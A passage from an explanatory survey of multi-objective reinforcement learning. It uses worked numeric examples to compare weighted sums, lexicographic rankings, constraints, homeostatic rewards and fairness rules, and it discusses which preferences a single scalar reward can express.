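The food module rates the left lever highest, and the water module rates the right lever highest. If each module could only recommend its top-rated lever, the agent would never consider the middle lever, which has the highest total rating. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had proposed adding up the modules' ratings, partly because this avoids the weaknesses of designs in which modules recommend actions.

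Dulberg and colleagues expect several benefits from modules. When the food module leads the agent to a new place, the water module learns about that place too, so the agent explores without acting at random. Each module may also need to learn about fewer features of the world, and may be less affected by changes that don't concern its need. Their simulations supported these expectations. Their paper *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports that modular agents also coped better than ordinary ones as the number of needs increased.

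This agent adds up the ratings without weighting them, unlike the reward bases model. Each network receives the bodily levels as input and has to learn how they affect the value of an action. The agent can therefore learn that the tenth drink is worth less than the first, which a fixed set of water values cannot express. But it may not behave sensibly at bodily levels it has never experienced.

Modules can also save computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, modelled people who walked through a virtual room while following a path, collecting targets and avoiding obstacles. Each of these tasks is a module with its own states, reward and discount factor. The value of heading for an object is simply

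reward × γ^distance

Suppose a target is worth 10 with γ = 0.8, and an obstacle is worth −10 with γ = 0.5. A step straight ahead leaves the walker 2 steps from the target and 1 from the obstacle, for a total of 6.4 − 5 = 1.4. A step to the side leaves the walker 3 steps from both, for a total of 5.12 − 1.25 = 3.87, so the walker steps aside.

If each of the three tasks has 100 states, the modules together have 300 states, while a single learner that tracks every combination has a million. The saving depends on being able to treat the tasks separately. In *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (2003), Sprague and Ballard warned that policies that are best for each task alone may work badly when an agent merges them. They therefore had the modules learn while the agent pursued all of its goals.

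### Are objectives agents?

Hayes and colleagues object to methods that treat the objectives of one agent as if they were agents themselves. These methods choose a policy by a vote among the objectives or by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own choice. Such methods find compromises between individuals with their own interests. A single user's objectives may differ greatly in importance and may affect one another, so a fair compromise between them is not necessarily what the user wants.

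The result of a vote also depends on how the designer divides up the objectives. If a car's designer splits comfort into quietness and smoothness, comfort gets two votes against one for safety, although nobody's preferences have changed. An equilibrium can even be worse for every objective than another possible outcome. Suppose a food module and a water module can each either share an animal's time or claim all of it. If both share, each gets 3 units. If only one claims all the time, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both do, each gets 1. Each module does better by claiming all the time, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 unit instead of 3.

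According to the guide, the comparison does work in the other direction, since an agent that cares about others can treat their welfare as objectives. It may then look for fair outcomes. For example, 5 for each of two people is fairer than 9 for one and 1 for the other, though the total is the same.

Defenders of modules can reply that the modules make predictions and the agent as a whole chooses by adding up their values, which is neither voting nor bargaining. If the designer splits comfort into two rewards that add up to the original one, the total stays the same. In the reward bases model, the drives also set an explicit weight for each objective, so the weighted sum is a utility function of the kind that Hayes and colleagues ask for. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds that the agent as a whole reaches the best policy if every module learns by Sarsa, from the actions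 that the agent takes, but not if each uses Q-learning.

This reply is weaker for the agent of Dulberg and colleagues, because a plain sum still has implicit weights, set by the scale of each module's reward. If the water module's reward were measured in units ten times smaller, its ratings would be ten times larger and would determine the action in most cases where the modules disagree. The guide's other objection, that objectives can affect one another in ways that separate values don't capture, applies to any weighted sum.

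## Priorities, limits and set-points

In a weighted sum, enough of one reward makes up for any loss of another, so a self-driving car rewarded for distance and penalised for crashes will accept a crash if it gains enough kilometres. Many designers would rather put some objectives first, or keep them within limits, whatever the gain elsewhere. Animals also need some things, such as food, only up to a point, beyond which more is too much.

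### Ranking the objectives

A lexicographic ranking works like the order of words in a dictionary. The first objective decides between two policies unless they tie on it. In that case the second decides, and so on. Suppose a car can take three routes:

| Route | Crashes per million trips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 10.0 | 60 |
| Ring road | 10.1 | 25 |
| City centre | 30.0 | 20 |

If safety comes first, the car takes the coast road. Compared with the ring road, this adds 35 minutes to every trip and prevents one crash in ten million trips, or more than 600 years of extra travel per crash prevented. A faster ring road wouldn't change the choice. Two measured risks are almost never exactly equal, so travel time would hardly ever matter.

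Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) warn in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* that a strict ranking can be too rigid for this reason. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) found an extreme case in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where they tested agents in a grid with unsafe squares and random pushes that sometimes moved the agent. The safest agent put safety first and earned no reward. The ranking may not be the only cause, since two other agents with the same priorities earned more reward than any of the rival safety methods, though they were less safe than the first.

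### Thresholds and slack

One remedy is to stop counting an objective once there is enough of it. In 1998, Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated this with Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food. If it eats from one, somebody may steal the other, so it guards both and starves. Here is a version with numbers, in which the ass needs 5 meals a week to survive:

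| Policy | Meals per week | Meals, capped at 5 | Plates stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat when hungry | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Eat all the time | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Without the cap, ranking food first selects "eat all the time". With the cap, the last two policies tie on food, and "eat when hungry" ranks higher because it involves fewer stolen plates.

Slack is the other remedy. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with a journey. A threshold is "I need to get there in 30 minutes", while slack is "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". If the fastest route takes 25 minutes, both allow any route of up to 30 minutes. If traffic raises the fastest time to 40 minutes, no route meets the threshold, but the slack allows any route of up to 48 minutes. A threshold therefore suits a designer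 who knows how much is enough, while slack is more useful when the designer doesn't know what is achievable.

Wray and colleagues introduced a version of slack that covers a whole run. If the agent may lose a total of δ on the first objective, each action may lose at most (1 − γ)δ, because losing that much at every step adds up to

(1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ

With a slack of 10 seconds and γ = 0.9, each action may add up to 1 second. A car with a single chance to take a much easier road that adds 3 seconds therefore couldn't take it, even though the whole trip would stay well within the 10 seconds. Tercan and Prabhu note that slack small enough for the guarantee is generally too small to express what users want.

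Wray and colleagues tested their method on street maps of ten American cities. The car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. Travel time came first, with 10 seconds of slack, unless the driver was tired, in which case avoiding manual driving came first. On the Boston map, the plan took direct routes with an alert driver and longer, self-driving routes with a tired one. Computing these plans took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum.

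### How an agent learns a ranking

Skalse and colleagues' version of Q-learning keeps a separate value for each objective and filters the actions in order of priority. Suppose a robot has learned these values:

| Action | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1.00 | 0 |
| Go round | −1.05 | 6 |
| Cut across | −2.00 | 9 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot first keeps only the actions whose safety value is within 0.1 of the best, which leaves "wait" and "go round". It then picks the faster one, "go round". With no tolerance, it would wait.

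The learning rule for speed values uses the same safety filter, taking the max only over next actions that pass it. Otherwise the speed values would include the benefit of later shortcuts that the robot's priorities rule out.

This method converges to the right policy in finite problems if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance is smaller than any true difference between two actions' values. Designers can rarely know in advance how small those differences are. With a larger tolerance τ, the agent may lose up to τ/(1 − γ) on each of the first two objectives. In this example, that limit is 1 if γ = 0.9.

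Thresholds are harder to learn. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a typical rule, in which the agent keeps every action whose value reaches the threshold, or only the best action if none does. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of food in total and already has 8. One action yields 2 more units of food and 5 of water, and the other yields 6 of food and no water. The first is better because it meets the food threshold and also provides water. But an agent that counts only future rewards takes the second, because neither 2 nor 6 reaches 10 and 6 is larger. As with other nonlinear utility functions, the agent has to remember what it has already received.

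*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that, if objectives are strictly ranked and preferences don't depend on the past, some policy that looks only at the current state is best from every starting point. This is not generally true when an agent has to respect a limit. An agent also needs memory if its first objective is to minimise the worst single cost, such as the most dangerous stretch of a route. The planning method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) therefore records the worst cost so far, even while minimising lower-ranked total costs.

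Filtering requires a list of actions, which a robot with continuous movements doesn't have. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead filters the changes to the policy. Suppose safety improves fastest if the policy's two parameters change in the direction (1, 0), and speed improves fastest in the direction (−1, 2). The second direction would reduce safety, so the algorithm removes the part that does so and moves in the direction (0, 2). Speed then improves and, for a small enough step, safety stays about the same. Hu and Luo's method, by contrast, looks for a direction that improves every objective.

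Qiu and colleagues' agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. After a million training steps, two earlier ranking methods did better at reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle, while the new method completed all three tasks. It also had to train on a random number of the top priorities at each update. Without this, the agent gathered most of its experience near the lower-ranked goals and learned too little about the rest. The tests covered only simple navigation with a fixed order of priorities.

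A ranking also can't help if the agent fails to learn the first objective. When Skalse and colleagues trained agents to drive through a busy junction, the agents crashed about as often as a random driver, whichever method was used. The researchers call this failing gracefully because the agents still earned more reward, the second objective, but a real car that failed this way would still be dangerous.

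### Keeping costs within a limit

A constrained method maximises one reward while keeping the average total of another, usually a cost, below a limit. For example, a car might have to arrive as early as possible while braking hard no more than twice per trip on average. The designer sets the limit in a familiar unit, and the algorithm finds the weight.

It does this with a penalty λ (lambda), known as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent learns from the reward minus λ times the cost, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the penalty:

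λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − limit))

where η (eta) is a step size. Suppose the limit is 2, the measured cost is 5 and the step size is 0.1. The penalty then rises by 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3, for example from 1.0 to 1.3. If the cost falls to 1, the penalty drops by 0.1. The max keeps it from going below zero, where the agent would earn a bonus for braking hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty as a learned price for breaking the limit.

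Unlike a ranking, a limit gives the agent no reason to reduce the cost further once it is low enough. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend ranking for designers who want as much safety as possible but don't know how much is achievable. Neither approach guarantees safe behaviour during training. The penalty rises only after the agent has broken the limit.

The penalty often overshoots. Suppose the mining company wants as much as possible of the first mineral and at least 4 tonnes of the second. The algorithm now pays a bonus of λ for each tonne of the second mineral, and raises it when there is too little. Policy A, worth (10, 0), scores 10, and policy B, worth (0, 10), scores 10λ. If the agent finds the best policy in each round, this happens:

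| Round | λ | Policy | Second mineral | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 0 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | A | 0 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | B | 10 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | A | 0 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | B | 10 | −0.6 |

In round 6, λ is back at 0.5 and the cycle repeats. Over a full cycle, the average output is (6, 4), which just meets the limit, but the agent ends up with either A or B depending on when training stops. The mixed site C, worth (4, 4), would meet the limit every season. The algorithm never chooses C because it maximises a weighted sum in each round.

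Oscillation also occurs when behaviour changes smoothly. The penalty keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. The penalty therefore peaks when the cost reaches the limit, and it pushes the cost far below. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adds two terms from control engineering to the penalty, one that depends on how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and one that depends on how fast the cost is changing. These terms respond immediately, and they damped the oscillations in the paper's experiments. Researchers were still working on more responsive updates in 2026.

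The accumulated part can still grow too large if the agent starts out unsafe. An excess of 3 in each of ten rounds adds up to 30. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the total with a weighted average of past excesses, which could never go above 3 here.

### When the agent cannot meet every limit

Suppose the limit is 2 but no policy has a cost below 3. The penalty then rises by at least 0.1 in every round. Eventually the agent almost ignores the reward and only tries to reduce the cost. If two limits conflict, both penalties keep rising, and the compromise depends partly on the units the designer used to measure the two costs.

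Priorities can settle such conflicts. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a lane change, where avoiding a collision comes before staying in the lane, which comes before keeping the right speed. Tercan and Prabhu describe a simple procedure in which the designer first checks whether the agent can meet the most important limit alone, then adds the others in order of importance, stopping when the agent can't meet them all. Each step requires solving a separate constrained problem. Another method, by Uchibe and Doya, drops the limits that the agent is breaking most badly. Tercan and Prabhu object that one of these might be the most important.

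### Rewards from set-points

The reward bases model uses bodily needs to weight separately learned values. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead builds the needs into the reward. It defines reward as a fall in the body's total distance from its set-points, the ideal levels of things such as glucose, water and temperature.

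In a simple version, the distance is the sum of the squared deficits. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water, so its distance is 3² + 1² = 10. A unit of food reduces this to 2² + 1² = 5 and earns a reward of 5. A unit of water reduces it to 3² + 0² = 9 and earns 1. If the animal keeps eating and doesn't drink, each unit of food earns less than the one before:

| Unit of food | Deficit afterwards | Distance afterwards | Reward |
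|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The fourth unit takes the animal past its set-point and brings a penalty. The animal in this model also avoids risk. From the same deficit of 3, a guaranteed 2 units of food gives a reward of 8, while a coin flip between 4 units and nothing gives only 4 on average.

Keramati and Gutkin's general formula raises each deficit to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. If n is 4 and m is 2, a unit of water is worth 1 to an animal that is 1 unit short of water and not hungry. If the animal is also 3 units short of food, the same unit is worth only √82 − √81, or about 0.06. This matches evidence that one strong need can suppress another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

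With this reward, discounting also serves a purpose, because it favors paths that keep the distance small. Suppose the distance starts at 10 and can reach 0 by way of either 5 or 20. Without discounting, both paths give a total reward of 10 (5 + 5 and −10 + 20). With γ = 0.9, the first gives 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 and the second gives −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the policy that maximizes total reward also minimizes the discounted sum of the distances.

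Animals can prepare for needs before they arise. In one experiment, rats received alcohol each day after a warning signal, and their body temperature fell. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, and when the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to warm itself up in the same way. They argue that a theory in which current need multiplies a stored value can't explain this, because the temperature is still normal when the signal is given.

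But the reward is a single number, so an agent that learns only from it is no better than an ordinary temporal-difference learner at adjusting to a new need. The hungry animal got a reward of 5 from one unit of food, but an agent given only the 5 can't work out that the same food would bring −1 when it is full. Adding the bodily levels to the state doesn't help with levels the agent has never experienced. In one simulation, an agent that started 30 units from its set-point never went more than 40 units away in a million steps, which kept it out of danger but meant it learned nothing about larger deficits.

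The problem comes from what the agent stores, not from the use of set-points. Keramati and Gutkin also describe an agent that learns how much food or water each action brings, then calculates the reward from its current deficits. Because it stores the two amounts separately, it can revalue an action immediately when its deficits change.

That calculation relies on an estimate of the food's effect, which the animal gets from taste and smell. Errors in the estimate lead to bad choices. Suppose very tasty food adds a bonus of 2 per unit to the true reward. The first unit past the set-point then gives a reward of −1 + 2 = 1, so the animal eats it. The next gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the animal stops one unit past its set-point.

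*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach to neural networks. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover rewards without an obvious set-point, such as novelty or company.

### Favouring the worst-served objective

The mine's owner judges each season by the smaller of the two tonnages. This is the maximin rule, which picks the policy whose worst result is best. Like a strict ranking, it can give up a lot of one reward for very little of another. The owner would choose (4, 4) over (3.9, 20), giving up 16 tonnes of one mineral to keep a tenth of a tonne of the other.

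A softer version takes a weighted average in which worse results count more. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) includes one in which a number α controls how much more they count. If each result x has a weight proportional to e^(−αx), the outcome (4, 4) always scores 4, while (3.9, 20) scores about 6.6 with α = 0.1 but only 3.9 with α = 1. Very good results get almost no weight, so improving one can lower the score. With α = 1, raising output of the second mineral from 5 to 20 tonnes lowers the score from about 4.17 to 3.9. The policy with the highest score may then lie outside the Pareto front.

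Gini-type rules, which economists use to measure inequality, avoid this by fixing the weights in advance. They sort the results from worst to best and give the largest weight to the worst. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, (4, 4) scores 4, (10, 0) scores 3 and (3.9, 20) scores 8.73. More of either mineral always raises the score. Weights of 1 and 0 give the maximin rule, and equal weights give the ordinary average.

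All of these rules depend on the units used. If the company measured the first mineral in kilograms and the second in tonnes, the second would nearly always have the smaller number, and the first would have almost no effect on the maximin rule's choice. A ranking or a set of limits doesn't need a common scale.

The rules make most sense when each objective is a different person's welfare, the case that Hayes and colleagues accept. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) present *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* partly as a contribution to algorithmic fairness. Their method has a provable approximation guarantee for nonlinear preferences under ESR, which scores each run before averaging the scores.

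## Which preferences a single reward can express

Strict rankings, limits and the maximin rule all forbid trades that a weighted sum would accept. But a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so perhaps another kind could reproduce these rules. That depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses the view that rewards are a notation for preferences between policies, and many different rewards can stand for the same preferences. Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences have a matching reward.

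### Five conditions

They start from histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did. Since the world and the policy may both involve chance, each policy amounts to a gamble over histories, and a goal is a ranking of such gambles. A reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce the ranking if it meets five conditions, and not otherwise. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. For the mine's owner, they are:

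- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the owner prefers one or is indifferent. An owner who simply can't compare them breaks this condition.
- **Transitivity.** An owner who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** An owner who prefers A to B also prefers "A on heads, D on tails" to "B on heads, D on tails". Mixing the same third option into both sides changes nothing.
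- **Continuity.** If the owner prefers A to C and C to D, some gamble between A and D is exactly as good as C.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by a discount factor, which may depend on the step but not on the futures. The better future therefore never becomes the worse one.

If the first four conditions hold, every history has a utility, and a gamble is worth the average utility of its outcomes. The last condition makes it possible to split that utility into rewards:

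u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future)

This is the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

A group's preferences can easily be intransitive, even if every member's are transitive. Suppose three partners own the mine. One ranks the policies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single reward fits these preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that such cycles limit any scalar reward learned from many people's pooled judgements, however finely it distinguishes between the options.

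Strict rankings break continuity because they can leave no break-even gamble, as when a designer would not accept any extra risk of a crash, however much time it saved. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner. If the other three classical conditions hold without continuity, a decision-maker can still compare gambles by expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers in order of priority. Two numbers are enough if only one kind of outcome is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable, and preferences among the safe outcomes are continuous.

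### Why no reward can favour the coin flip

Under SER, the mine's owner judges by the smaller of the two averages, so the coin flip scores 5 while A and B score 0. For an agent that maximises expected reward, the value of the coin flip is

½ × value of A + ½ × value of B

which is never more than the larger of the two. No reward can make the coin flip better than both A and B, as the owner wants. Giving the agent a memory doesn't help, because the formula holds for any way of scoring histories.

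The owner's preference violates independence. A and B tie, so independence implies that replacing A with B on one side of the coin should make no difference. But the coin then gives B on both sides, and the owner thinks B is worse than the original coin flip.

Limits on averages can break independence too. Suppose the company wants as much as possible of the first mineral and an average of at least 4 tonnes of the second. It prefers C, worth (4, 4), to A, worth (10, 0), because A breaks the limit. If each is mixed half and half with B, the mixture with C averages (2, 7) and the mixture with A averages (5, 5). Both meet the limit, and the mixture with A yields more of the first mineral, so the preference reverses.

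### Preferences that depend on the past

The owner's preferences under ESR satisfy the four classical conditions but violate the condition on time. In the earlier two-step example, the futures (4, 0) and (0, 4) have equal utility on their own, but after a first step of (4, 0) their utilities are 0 and 4, respectively. This violates the condition because multiplying a difference of 0 by any discount factor gives 0, not 4.

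Letting the reward depend on the whole history solves this problem. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four classical conditions are then enough. The designer can give the utility as a reward at the end of the run if the state includes the running total for each mineral. If rewards are discounted, the agent also needs to keep track of time.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already shown that some simple tasks have no suitable reward if it can depend only on the current state and action. Here is a version of one of their counterexamples. A robot visits two rooms in turn, north and south, and leaves the light on or off in each. Its owner wants exactly one room lit and doesn't mind which. Let N be the total discounted reward that the robot earns in the north room, and S the total in the south room:

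| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| North on, south off | yes | N(on) + S(off) |
| North off, south on | yes | N(off) + S(on) |
| Both on | no | N(on) + S(on) |
| Both off | no | N(off) + S(off) |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, all four tie. The task becomes easy if the robot's state includes the light in the other room, because the designer can then reward the robot for leaving the two lights set differently.

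For a similar reason, no reward can express "always move in the same direction" if the agent knows only its position on a grid. Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues picked sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and in nearly all the settings they tried, some of these sets had no matching reward. They also provide an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists and finds one if it does.

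### What it means to express a task

These results depend on how much the reward must express. If it only has to make one particular deterministic policy the best, a suitable reward always exists. The designer can give the agent 1 whenever it does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. The mining company could get policy C this way, but only if it already knew that it wanted C.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because an agent in a complex problem rarely finds the best policy and the reward must also be right about the imperfect ones. They prove that a scalar reward with the same states and discount factor can match a rule for combining average rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. This rules out strict rankings, limits and maximin (maximising the average reward of the worst-served objective),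 apart from special cases. One such case is maximin when the same objective is always the worst served.

Skalse and Abate also show that a single reward cannot express some attitudes to risk. Rewarding an agent with the square root of each payment makes it cautious if there is only one payment. With several payments, the total reward also depends on how the money is divided. Two payments of 50 dollars give a total reward of about 14.1, while one payment of 100 dollars gives 10. For discount factors of at least 0.5, they prove that if two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns differ only in scale and by a constant. Therefore, no reward on the original states can turn every return into its square root. Adding the running total to the state removes this limit as well.

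No single reward can express an instruction such as "you should always be able to return to the start" in every building, even if the reward depends on everything the robot has done. A designer who knows the building can list the places with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them, but the list would be wrong in another building. The instruction concerns what the robot could do, and a record of what it did doesn't contain that.

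### Work, play and different discount rates

Objectives can also conflict because they discount the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two values gives

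| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow on. But the same table applies tomorrow, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this can't be avoided in general while the reward depends only on the current state and action. Specifically, no method of combining objectives with different discount factors can at once meet the classical conditions, let every objective count, be indifferent between two options whenever all the objectives are, and keep the agent's preferences consistent over time. The reward bases model would have the same problem if each reward type had its own discount factor.

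The agent can fix this by remembering one extra number per objective. After each day, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. On the second day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more and then working is now worth 2.68, while working immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis suggests letting their influence fade gradually, and admits that how to balance present and future preferences is a question of values.

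### The reply to "Reward is enough"

In reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums miss some policies, that no single number can represent a strict ranking, and that an agent that receives only the total reward has no information to help it adapt when its goals change.

Defenders of scalar rewards can reasonably reply that a nonlinear utility and a memory recover the policies that weighted sums miss, at least when users care about single runs. The mine's owner gets policy C this way.

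A single reward can approximate a strict ranking by using a very large penalty. In the example of the three routes, any penalty above 350 million minutes per crash makes the car choose the coast road. In a finite problem, some penalty always gives the same best policy as the ranking, although no numerical score can reproduce the ranking of all possible gambles. To set the penalty, the designer has to know how small the differences in risk can be, and such a large penalty may make learning harder.

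Changing goals are a more serious problem for an agent that learned from a single reward. Its designer can add the current goal to the state, but the agent then has to practise with many goals in advance. The theorems about expressing preferences don't cover this problem, because it concerns what an agent can learn from its experience.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, and that the value the brain places on food or water changes with need. But a scalar reward can depend on the body's state, as it does in Keramati and Gutkin's model. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes the reward hypothesis but accepts that having many drives is not enough to refute it. It argues that the hypothesis has trouble with needs that work as minimum requirements.

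Evolution might even support the case for a single reward, since selection for reproduction alone produced animals with many internal rewards. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent could in theory develop in the same way, but reply that it would have to change its own internal structure and that designing the separate rewards directly is more practical. They may well be right, but this is an argument about engineering rather than about which preferences a single reward can express.

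Vamplew and colleagues' last objection is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for every round pebble it collects and eventually learns to use tools, persuade people and build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to a thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. A second reward would make the agent safer only if it covered what the first one left out.

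### Reaching the whole front with weighted sums

A mathematical result also supports the use of a single reward. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the average values of policies which look only at the current state form a convex set, one without dents, if the policies may act at random. Every point on the Pareto front is then optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives. Researchers had long assumed that the set had dents that weighted sums can't reach. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) stresses that the convexity result holds only for random policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a related theorem. With two objectives, for any utility of the averages that rises whenever one objective improves and the other stays the same, some mixture of at most two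 deterministic policies is the best choice.

In the mining example, the coin flip is optimal only when both weights are exactly 0.5, and then A, B and every other mixture of the two are equally good. A tiny error in the weights makes the agent always choose A or always choose B, and even the exact weights don't determine which mixture it learns.

Lu and colleagues' solution is to add a bonus for randomness to every reward. Suppose the company can choose only between A and B, and the bonus is 2 times the entropy of the choice, a standard measure of how unpredictable it is. The best probability of choosing A is then

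| Weight on the first mineral | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 |

With the bonus, each set of weights has only one best policy, and that policy changes gradually as the weights change. On four simulated robot tasks, Lu and colleagues' algorithm did better than earlier weighted-sum methods, and its results varied less between training runs. But the bonus also changes the problem, and final performance dropped when they made it too large.

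Chen and colleagues are among the researchers who cite the result to justify weighted sums, but the basic policy they describe always takes the action it rates highest, so it can't produce the mixtures the result depends on. The result also covers only average outcomes, so it doesn't help an owner who wants both minerals every season.

### Which preferences are rational

In 2022, Miura proved that lists of rewards can express strictly more than a single reward when both depend only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues accept this, but note that the additional preferences always break at least one of their conditions. Researchers agree on the theorems but disagree about whether breaking a condition is a fault in the preferences or in the reward hypothesis.

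The condition on time is the easiest to give up. An agent can reasonably care about balance over a whole season, and a scalar reward can express that preference if the state includes a longer memory.

Independence is harder to judge. An owner who cares about averages probably does so because the mine operates for many seasons and the minerals can be stored. In that case, the owner can score the whole period as one run. Over 100 seasons of coin flips, the smaller total is about 460 tonnes on average, compared with 400 for policy C. A scalar reward given at the end would therefore favour the coin flip over C without violating independence. Many SER preferences may be ESR preferences over a longer run.

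That doesn't explain the case of a parent with one treat and two children, who may prefer tossing a coin to simply picking a child because the toss gives both a fair chance. A defender of independence can include the toss in the history, so that getting the treat after a fair toss counts as a better outcome than getting it by favouritism. This works, but redescribing outcomes this way could make almost any preference satisfy the conditions, which would then rule out very little.

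There is also evidence that people often break the classical conditions in practice. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behavior is different from their goals. That distinction is reasonable for one person, who may want to correct an inconsistency after noticing it, but it is less convincing for the three partners at the mine, since none of them has made a mistake. If they want an agent with a scalar reward, they first have to agree on a rule that overrides at least one of their majority votes, and they can't derive that rule from any theorem about rewards.

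## When separately learned values can be added

Even when a weighted sum of rewards expresses a user's goal perfectly, the designer may want the agent to learn a separate value for each reward so that the weights can change later. These values add up correctly if they all describe the same policy, as in the derivation of the reward bases model. But a learning agent looks for the best policy, and the best policy for getting food is rarely the best one for getting water.

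### A choice between two juices

Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, illustrate the problem with an agent that makes two choices in a row. It first goes left or right, and its second choice then determines how much it gets of two juices. These payoffs reproduce the values they report:

| First choice | Second choice | Juice 1 | Juice 2 | Total with weights of 0.5 |
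|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Left | B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Right | B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Right | C | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

The best total is 3.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right, so the agent should go right.

Suppose the agent instead uses Q-learning for each juice separately. For juice 1, it learns a value of 7 for left and 1 for right. For juice 2, it learns 3 for left and 9 for right. The weighted sums are

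left: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5

right: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5

The agent is therefore indifferent and goes left half the time. The left path's value of 5 combines 7 units of juice 1 from option A with 3 units of juice 2 from option B, but the agent can have only one of these options.

The agent gets the second choice right, because no choices follow it, so the values are just the payoffs. If option B on the left gave 4 rather than 3 units of juice 2, the sum for left would rise to 5.5 and the agent would prefer left, although the best total there would still be 3.5.

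The mistake comes from the "max" in Q-learning. For any non-negative weights,

max (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂) ≤ w₁ max Q₁ + w₂ max Q₂

The left side uses one action for both rewards, while the right side uses a separate action for each. The sum of separately learned values is therefore never too low. It is exact if one policy is best for every reward, and the overestimate is largest where the rewards conflict most.

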